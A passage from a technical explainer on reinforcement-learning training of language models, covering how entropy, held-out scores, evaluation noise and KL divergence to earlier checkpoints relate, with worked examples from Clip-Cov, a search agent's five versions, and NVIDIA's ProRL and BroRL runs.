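The formula describes how the score and entropy change together in runs that nobody interfered with. In those runs R falls as H rises, but this doesn't show that lowering the entropy would raise the score. The ceiling doesn't show that raising the entropy would do so either, although more entropy may let the run improve for longer.

Timing alone could produce much of the fit. On average, the 11 runs had 73% of their entropy loss and 76% of their score gain in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Any two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other.

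Cui and colleagues' interventions did not follow this pattern. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not beat the other methods they compared. A KL penalty also kept entropy steady, but accuracy got worse. Their own methods, described below, raised both entropy and accuracy. They found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and final performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also leaves open whether entropy directly affects performance.

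*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that even the correlation depends on the task. All its runs trained on mathematics, and the rank correlations between entropy and score were:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | +0.09 | +0.46 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | −0.13 | +0.59 |
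| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.63 | −0.32 |

On AMC 2023, higher entropy went with solving more problems at least once but not with solving them more reliably. On IFEval, it went with solving problems more reliably but not with solving more of them at least once.

The same experiments included a controller that aimed to keep entropy at its level before training, about 0.37 nats. Entropy finished at 0.31 nats, compared with 0.018 for GRPO with the same number of updates per batch. Average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% before training to 45.4% with the controller and 45.0% without it, so the model did not have to give up its entropy to improve. But the high-entropy model did worse on programming, which it had not trained on, scoring 6.3% compared with 12.4% for the low-entropy model.

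### Five versions of a search agent

Verma's search agent shows what this ambiguity means in practice. It is a four-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Verma went through five versions while trying to keep its entropy under control:

| Version | Entropy control | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats in 250 steps |
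| v2 and v3 | Entropy bonus | Collapsed with a weak bonus, exploded with a strong one |
| v4 | Higher upper clipping limit | Collapsed later |
| v5 | Higher limit and covariance-based clipping | Declined slowly from about 0.73 toward 0.64 nats |

Verma describes v1 as a run that appeared to be working but had stopped learning, because its attempts at each question had become too similar. Verma concludes from v2 and v3 that a fixed bonus has no stable setting. Two versions can't establish that, though Magistral's opposite results with a single coefficient also suggest it.

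In v5, entropy swung up and down less and less, then declined slowly. Verma first recorded an equilibrium at 0.73, but corrected this when data from step 750 showed that entropy was still falling. Accuracy on two question sets had improved since step 500, so Verma regards the decline as healthy.

These versions are a development history, not a controlled experiment. The closest to a control is a run that used v5's reward without covariance-based clipping. Its entropy also stayed up, so the clipping was not what prevented collapse, at least in that setup. However, the run's accuracy fluctuated, and it got worse at questions that need several searches.

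### How covariance-based clipping works

Verma took the method from Cui and colleagues, who call it Clip-Cov. For every token i in a batch, it calculates

cᵢ = (ln πᵢ − average ln π) × (Aᵢ − average A)

where πᵢ is the token's probability and Aᵢ its advantage. The average of c over the batch is the covariance between log-probability and advantage. In a simplified model of training, entropy falls when this covariance is positive and rises when it is negative.

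Suppose the average log-probability in a batch is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. Four tokens would then have these values of c:

| Token's probability | In a right answer (A = +1) | In a wrong answer (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1% | −4.3 | +4.3 |

The two positive values belong to the updates that sharpen the policy, by making a likely token likelier or an unlikely one less likely.

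Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with c between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch (200 in a million), and leaves them out of the update. Verma used the same bounds and percentage. So few tokens can matter because the values of c are very uneven. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, c averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 across the top 0.02%.

The clip seems mainly to keep rare tokens from becoming even rarer, much as GRPO's lower clipping limit does, although Verma explains it as a restraint on tokens that are already likely. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so in the example the first factor is at most 0.3 for a likely token. With eight attempts per prompt, GRPO's advantages can't exceed about 2.6, so c stays below 0.8 and the clip never drops such a token. Nearly all the tokens it can drop are unlikely ones in wrong answers. At v5's entropy of about 0.7 nats, the clip could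 drop a near-certain token, but only if the advantage were above 1.4.

In Cui and colleagues' tests, Clip-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. It is less clear that the covariance explains the gain. *Revisiting Entropy* also tested dropping a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages. This gave an average mathematics accuracy of 44.9%, against 45.0% with Clip-Cov, although entropy finished much lower (0.06 nats against 0.21) and pass@64 was almost three points lower.

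Clip-Cov does not guarantee stability either. In one of Yu and colleagues' Clip-Cov runs, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. During the failure, most batches had no variation in reward to learn from and no tokens for the clip to act on. Verma's figures for v5 go only to step 750, so they cannot show whether it would fail later.

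### When low entropy is a false alarm

The search agent's first version ended with an entropy of 0.070 nats, which Verma counts as a collapse. In a later group of runs, entropy dropped to between 0.05 and 0.08 nats, and at least one of those runs was still improving.

That run trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Verma combined two methods for stabilising such models and stopped the run at around step 50 because its entropy had fallen below a preset floor. The held-out score was still going up, so Verma later resumed it:

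| Step | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | 0.508 | 0.586 | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.652 |

Following the entropy rule would have lowered the run's score by almost seven points, below the 0.61 target Verma had set. The run had the best held-out score in its group.

Low-entropy alarms are likely to be false often, because entropy normally falls during successful training. In Cui and colleagues' 11 runs, an alarm set at half the starting entropy would typically have gone off within the first 200 steps, with about a quarter or more of the total improvement still to come.

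Verma therefore stopped classifying runs by their entropy level and described four regimes instead:

| Regime | Entropy | Held-out score | Verma's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive fork entropy | Stays up at the fork tokens | Rises | Continue |
| Productive compression | Falls, while rewards still vary | Rises | Continue until the score levels off |
| Wasted compression | Falls, and rewards stop varying | Levels off or falls | Stop or reset |
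| Sprayed entropy | Rises everywhere | Doesn't move | Aim exploration at the forks |

The resumed run is the example of productive compression. Verma first called its low entropy wasted but revised this judgment after seeing the scores.

The regimes are more useful for describing a run so far than for predicting how it will continue. Productive and wasted compression can look identical until the held-out score levels off. Reward variance may help distinguish them earlier if it is plotted alongside the mean reward.

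Whether a run's entropy counts as useful also depends on the score used to judge it. Verma's example of productive fork entropy is a 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, whose entropy held steady at 0.4 to 0.5 nats while its reward climbed to 0.8. This appears to be the run whose pass@64 fell by one problem in the earlier comparison. When Verma tested a checkpoint from the same experiment on AIME problems with the model's extended reasoning mode switched on, accuracy had fallen from 45.8% to 22.2%, far more than the variation between repeated tests. Training can improve a model on its training task while damaging a related ability, so the held-out set needs to include abilities that the model should keep.

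### How far to trust the score

The vertical axis has errors of its own. If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n questions has a 95% margin of about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At an accuracy of 50%, this gives:

| Questions | Margin on one score | Margin on the difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points | ±23.1 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.9 points |
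| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |

The last column assumes that each checkpoint answers different questions.

Verma initially chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. Between steps 500 and 750, v5 improved by 8.4 points on one dataset and 5.6 on the other, or about three and two more correct answers. Even if no question went from right to wrong, three changes would all be improvements one time in eight by chance. So there is very little evidence that v5's slow loss of entropy was healthy. Noise might also explain some of the zigzag in the run without Clip-Cov, if Verma used the small question sets there too.

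Picking the highest of many noisy scores biases the result upward. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each gets an independent score on 36 questions. The highest score will average about 63%. Verma saw drops of roughly this size when retesting v5's best checkpoint on 500 questions per dataset, with accuracy falling from 66.7% to 55.6% on one dataset and from 41.7% to 35.0% on the other.

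Evaluation scores can disagree even with many questions. Two evaluations of v5 with 500 questions per dataset gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. Verma suspects a difference in the test files, the search tool, the answer checking or the checkpoint, and treats the absolute score as unresolved. v5 ranked first in both evaluations. An evaluation used to follow a run over time has to stay exactly the same from start to finish.

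Using the same questions every time also makes changes easier to detect, because only the questions whose result changes affect the comparison. If 40 of 500 questions go from wrong to right and 20 go from right to wrong, the score rises by four points. The margin of error on that change is about 1.96 × √60 / 500, or three points, which is half the margin for two separate sets of questions.

### Plotting the two together

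The plot has one point per evaluation, with entropy on the horizontal axis and the held-out score on the vertical axis. Each point's entropy is the average over all training steps since the previous evaluation. Dividing it by the entropy at the start of the run helps, since levels differ so much between models and tasks. On that scale, v1 lost 63% of its entropy, while v5 lost 12% of its early level.

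The next step is to fit one straight line to entropy and another to the score over a sliding window of, say, the last five evaluations, then draw an arrow from the fitted values at the start of the window to those at the end. With 500 questions, the change in score across the window has a margin of error of about 5.5 points if the errors are independent, and less if the questions are the same each time. With 36 questions, the margin is almost 21 points, so whether the arrow points up or down would usually be uninformative. A change smaller than the margin should count as flat.

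Verma's regimes cover only some of the possible directions. This table fills in the others, partly from the cases in earlier sections:

| | Entropy falling | Entropy steady | Entropy rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score rising** | Productive compression: continue | Useful exploration: continue | Probably useful, but check for a leak into unlikely tokens |
| **Score flat** | Finished or stuck: check pass@k and reward variance | Finished or stuck, or the test is too small | Probably degenerate: check where the entropy is |
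| **Score falling** | Wasted compression, or a habit such as repetition | A failure that entropy misses, such as template collapse | Explosion or surge: save the evidence and go back |

A single arrow suggests where to look but doesn't prove a cause, and it can quickly go out of date. The runs in *Quantile Advantage Estimation* moved from the upper right cell to the one below it by about step 100.

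In runs without entropy control, an engineer can fit a and b in Cui and colleagues' formula to the early evaluations and draw the curve on the plot as a reference. If later points fall well below the curve, the run is improving less for the entropy it loses than it did at first. The curve is no longer a fair reference once an entropy bonus, a controller or Clip-Cov is active.

The plot's main weakness is delay. With an evaluation every 25 steps, a window of five covers 100 steps. In Wang, Steeves and Liu's experiment with truncated sampling, accuracy was zero by the second evaluation, so the model had failed before a window of five could fill. The window suits slow drift. Comparing each new score with the previous one as well would help detect sudden failures.

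More frequent evaluation shortens the delay, and in a large run it can add little computation. Cui and colleagues generated 2,048 answers per training batch, so answering 500 test questions every 25 batches would increase the number of generated answers by only about 1%. In small runs like Verma's, the increase is much larger.

Entropy can help decide when to run the held-out test. If entropy moves sharply in either direction, the training software can save a checkpoint and test it without waiting for the next scheduled test. In Verma's mixture-of-experts run, such a test at step 50 would have shown that the score had risen by almost eight points in ten steps, and the run could have continued.

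## ProRL: long training and distance from earlier checkpoints

Over thousands of steps, a policy can change almost completely while its entropy stays the same, so a long run also needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. NVIDIA introduced ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, in May 2025 and described the training in detail two months later in *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). The 1.5-billion-parameter model could already reason step by step before this training, which used about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

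The team used GRPO with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

objective = GRPO objective − β KL(π‖π_ref), with β = 0.0001

Researchers disagree about whether such a penalty helps. *DAPO* (2025) dropped it because a model learning long reasoning may have to move far from where it started, and Mistral found that it mostly hindered training. *Scaling Up RL* counters that this argument applies more to raw base models than to models that already write coherent solutions. In its tests, the penalty slowed entropy collapse, as did a higher clipping limit and an adaptive entropy bonus.

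### Eight runs and their resets

In a long run, the penalty holds back useful changes as well as harmful ones. NVIDIA's remedy was to reset the reference from time to time, replacing π_ref with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimiser. The training went through eight runs:

| Run | Main change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, without instruction following | Held-out scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
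| 2 | Reset, same settings | Scores improved again |
| 3 | Instruction-following tasks added | Answers suddenly grew longer, with repetition and no proper ending |
| 4–5 | Penalty for answers that don't end properly | Gains levelled off |
| 6–7 | 32 attempts per prompt instead of 16, with two resets | Scores and answer length rose |
| 8 | Back to 16 attempts, with double the length limit | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

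The ProRL team reset the reference policy mainly when held-out scores fell or levelled off, or when the KL divergence spiked. They also logged entropy but don't attribute any reset to it. ProRL doesn't report how many steps passed between a KL spike and a stall in the scores, so it doesn't show how much warning a spike gives.

The first reset is the best evidence that resets help. When the team extended run 1 without one, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, whereas run 2, which followed the reset, kept improving with the same settings. But the reset changed the reference and the optimiser together, so either could be responsible. *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a later version of NVIDIA's recipe that resets the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if KL spikes or scores stall, but keeps the optimiser's state.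 Restarting the optimiser may therefore be unnecessary, though NVIDIA doesn't compare the two options.

It is also unclear why a fixed reference would stall training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a since-updated survey, the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective after a few hundred steps. But in the survey's gradient, the penalty's weight on a sampled token is β(π_ref/π − 1). With β = 0.0001, a token must be 10,000 times as likely under the reference as under the policy before the penalty outweighs an advantage of 1. If the sampler and trainer use the same distribution, at most one sampled token in 10,000 can be that extreme. The penalty's small gradients might still add up while the reward's gradients cancel out, but *Scaling Up RL* doesn't compare the two.

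Over the full training run, average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from formatting, since the original model failed even easy puzzles by putting its answers in the wrong tags. The validation set used to guide the resets overlapped with the final benchmarks, which may have inflated the scores slightly.

In ProRL too, higher entropy did not reliably mean better learning. Reducing GRPO's lower clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy, but the model learned less well.

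### Past 3,000 steps

ProRL v2 reached 3,000 steps, after which the same recipe produced little further improvement. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued from that checkpoint in two ways, with the usual 16 attempts per prompt or with 512. These are the scores from NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*:

| Checkpoint | Extra hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
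|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | | 60.14 | 51.43 | 59.06 |
| 3,000 steps | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 225 more, 16 attempts | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 more, 16 attempts | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 107 more, 512 attempts | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 419 more, 512 attempts | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

NVIDIA says that the 16-attempt run stagnated and then degraded, but the only noticeable decline was 0.65 points on puzzles, and programming scores were still improving. With equal computing time, the 512-attempt run scored 0.33 percentage points higher across more than 10,000 problem results, a statistically clear but small difference. Reaching the best scores in the table took almost three times as long as the longest 16-attempt run.

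More attempts help find rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its chance of at least one correct answer is 1.6% with 16 attempts and 40% with 512. The share of generated answers that came from prompts with mixed results rose from 41% to 62%. Liu, Lu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using more attempts. In their model of a single update, sampled tokens always push probability from wrong choices to right ones, but unsampled correct choices can lose probability. With more attempts, fewer correct choices go unsampled. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the 512-attempt runs also used eight times as many answers per step and a higher learning rate.

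*Aryabhata 2* (2026) later combined the two approaches to train a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, using a prolonged stage followed by one with larger groups.

### Does long training extend what a model can solve?

NVIDIA reports that pass@k rose along with pass@1 over thousands of steps, and that the trained model did well on tasks the original model always failed. If the original failed some puzzles among these tasks only because of its answer tags, success on those puzzles isn't evidence of new reasoning.

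*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. But in another test, on 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, the original model solved every one at least once in 64 attempts. This favours the view that training makes existing abilities more reliable, though 29 fairly easy problems can't show what happens on hard ones.

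*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training tends to stay within the original model's limits because the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. It proposes a curriculum to give those problems some external structure. Pass@64 did not improve in Verma's 200-step comparison, but that result does not settle whether ProRL's longer recipe would improve it.

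The answer also depends on how many attempts are a fair test, since 64 can easily miss a rare success. The evidence shows that small models can keep improving well past an early plateau, but it is much less clear that they learn to solve problems they could not solve before.

### Three distances from earlier policies

An engineer can measure the current policy's distance from any of three earlier checkpoints. The distance from the starting model shows the total change, and the distance from the last reference is what the penalty acts on. The distance from a checkpoint a fixed number of steps back, say 100, shows how fast the policy is changing now.

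Take a fork where the model initially chooses between routes A and B with equal probability. Training raises the probability of A to 65% at step 300, 70% at step 400 and 75% at step 500, and the engineer resets the reference at step 400:

| KL(new‖old), in nats | Step 400, before the reset | Step 400, after the reset | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the starting model | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.131 |
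| From the last reference | 0.082 | 0 | 0.006 |
| From 100 steps back | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The reset drops the KL from the reference to zero, but the policy still chooses A 70% of the time. Anyone who logs only this KL could mistake the reset for a recovery. Adding up the values between resets doesn't give the total distance either, since 0.082 + 0.006 is well below 0.131.

A reset can also make damage harder to undo. If the policy already has the 1% leak from the first section when it becomes the reference, its KL from that reference is zero, and the penalty then discourages removing the leak. When scores have fallen, a checkpoint from before the decline is a safer new reference. NVIDIA describes the new reference in ProRL v2 as the best checkpoint so far in one place and as the current policy in another.

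### Which direction reveals a leak

Suppose the old model in the running example gave each of the 100,000 junk tokens a probability of 10⁻¹², and the leak raised this to 10⁻⁷. At every position:

KL(old‖new) ≈ −ln 0.99 = 0.010 nats

KL(new‖old) ≈ 0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln(10⁻⁷/10⁻¹²) = 0.105 nats

Junk tokens barely count in KL(old‖new), which weights each token by its old probability. They count far more in KL(new‖old), which uses the new probability, because they have become 100,000 times as likely.

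For comparison, suppose there is no leak but the model learns to prefer one route at each fork, moving from 50/50 to 80/20. One token in 20 is a fork, so the averages per token are:

| In nats per token | The leak | Learning at the forks |
|---|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.105 | 0.010 |

With KL(old‖new), the leak looks just like the learning. With KL(new‖old), it stands out by a factor of ten.

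KL(old‖new) better reveals options the policy has abandoned. If one of two equally likely routes falls to 0.1%, KL(old‖new) at that fork is 2.76 nats and keeps growing as the route becomes rarer. KL(new‖old) is only 0.69 nats and can't exceed ln 2, so it makes sense to log both.

### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

Most trainers estimate KL from the tokens that the policy sampled, without summing over the vocabulary. The usual estimators of KL(π‖π_ref) are averages of simple functions of r = π_ref/π. For the leak, with the old model as the reference, they give:

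| Estimator | Formula | Average on the leak | On a sample without junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln r | 0.105 | −0.010 |
| k2 | ½ (ln r)² | 0.66 | 0.00005 |
| k3 | r − 1 − ln r | 0.105 | 0.00005 |

A 100-token sample has a 37% chance of containing no junk. All three estimators then miss the leak, and k1 is negative, which a true KL divergence can never be. k1 and k3 are right on average, but k2 is about six times too high here because it squares the large log-ratios. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found that k2 and k3 had smaller errors than k1 in small samples, but that k2's bias made it worse than k1 in large ones.

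*KDRL* (2025) mentions the option of summing over the whole vocabulary, which would give 0.105 at every position in this example. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes an unbiased estimator whose variance never exceeds that of k1.

An estimator can measure KL correctly and still give the wrong gradient. *KDRL* explains that k3 has the correct value on average but a biased gradient, while k2 has a biased value but the correct gradient on average. When k3 is part of the loss, its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), the direction that is barely sensitive to the leak. In the example, this gradient pushes down the scores of junk tokens about 11 times more weakly than the correct one would.

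This matters for ProRL because *Scaling Up RL* puts k3 in the loss. ProRL v2 switched to k2 but limits ln r to between −10 and 10. The leak's junk tokens have ln r = −11.5, which is outside that range, so a penalty in the loss is flat there and doesn't push those tokens down. Verma recommends subtracting k1 from the reward instead, which gives the right gradient when the policy trains on its own fresh samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that none of the configurations it examines is unbiased when the samples come from a different policy.

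### A probe with fixed prompts

The logged KL can also change simply because each batch contains different text. Verma avoids this by running a fixed set of neutral texts through the current model every 25 to 50 steps and comparing its next-token probabilities with those of the original model or an earlier checkpoint. Verma's full set of probes, which also tracks changes inside the network, adds about 9% overhead to training.

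The probe uses forward KL, which usually means KL(reference‖current). In that direction, the leak would measure only 0.010 nats, but the same two sets of probabilities also give KL(current‖reference) with almost no extra computation. Neutral texts can miss changes that affect only the training task, so the probe set should also include some task prompts.

Verma cautions that a higher KL means only that the model has changed more. In the example of learning at the forks, KL is the same whether the model has moved toward the right route or the wrong one. Two of Verma's mixture-of-experts runs avoided collapse in different ways but scored 55.5% and 65.0% at the same step. Verma found that the direction their internal representations had moved matched this difference in scores better than the distance did, although two runs are weak evidence.

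### Change without improvement

Policies can also keep changing when there is nothing left to gain. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action and usually choosing the highest. They measured how often the preferred action changed, using the share of probability that moved from one action to another. They did not use KL because it is infinite whenever two greedy policies choose different actions.

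In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after performance had stopped changing. Many policies can score equally well, for example when two routes lead to the same place or when an action has no effect.

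Some of this churn was useful. Agents often learned well without any deliberately random actions, because constant changes to the policy produced enough variety in what they did. When Schaul and colleagues both removed the random actions and reduced the churn, performance collapsed in most games. A policy with zero entropy at every step can therefore still explore over the course of training, which the usual entropy curve would not show.

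They attribute churn mainly to noisy updates of a network in which every update can affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) likewise describes changes in the network's outputs for states not in the training batch. The rates of churn may not carry over to language models, because a greedy policy switches actions completely when a tiny change reverses the order of two values, while a language model's probabilities change gradually. But the same caution applies to KL from the policy 100 steps earlier. A steady value shows that the policy is still changing, which doesn't establish that it is still learning.

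### Can the checkpoint still learn?

Training a checkpoint on something new is a more direct test of whether its remaining entropy is useful. Petrenko and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with GRPO, DAPO or REPO-R, a GRPO variant that adjusts the advantages to keep entropy near its starting level. They then trained the best checkpoint from each method on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. They also ran the experiment in the opposite order, and used three random seeds throughout.

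The models trained with GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed, did much worse on the second task, whichever task came first. Those trained with DAPO and especially REPO-R started the second stage with more entropy and kept exploring. Training on a second task gives better evidence of useful entropy than a high entropy reading does, because the remaining randomness has to help the model learn.

This comparison doesn't prove that entropy alone made the difference. Each method appears to have continued into the second stage, so GRPO's poor results could come partly from how it trains on the new task as well as from its starting checkpoint. A cleaner test would train every checkpoint, and the original model as a baseline, with the same algorithm and compute budget.

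Each test should also use the same number of attempts per prompt, and enough of them to find rare successes. ProRL's 3,000-step checkpoint barely improved with 16 attempts but learned more with 512, so a test with few attempts could have led to rejecting it too early. Each test is itself a training run, so it is best reserved for a few important checkpoints, such as the candidates for the next reference.
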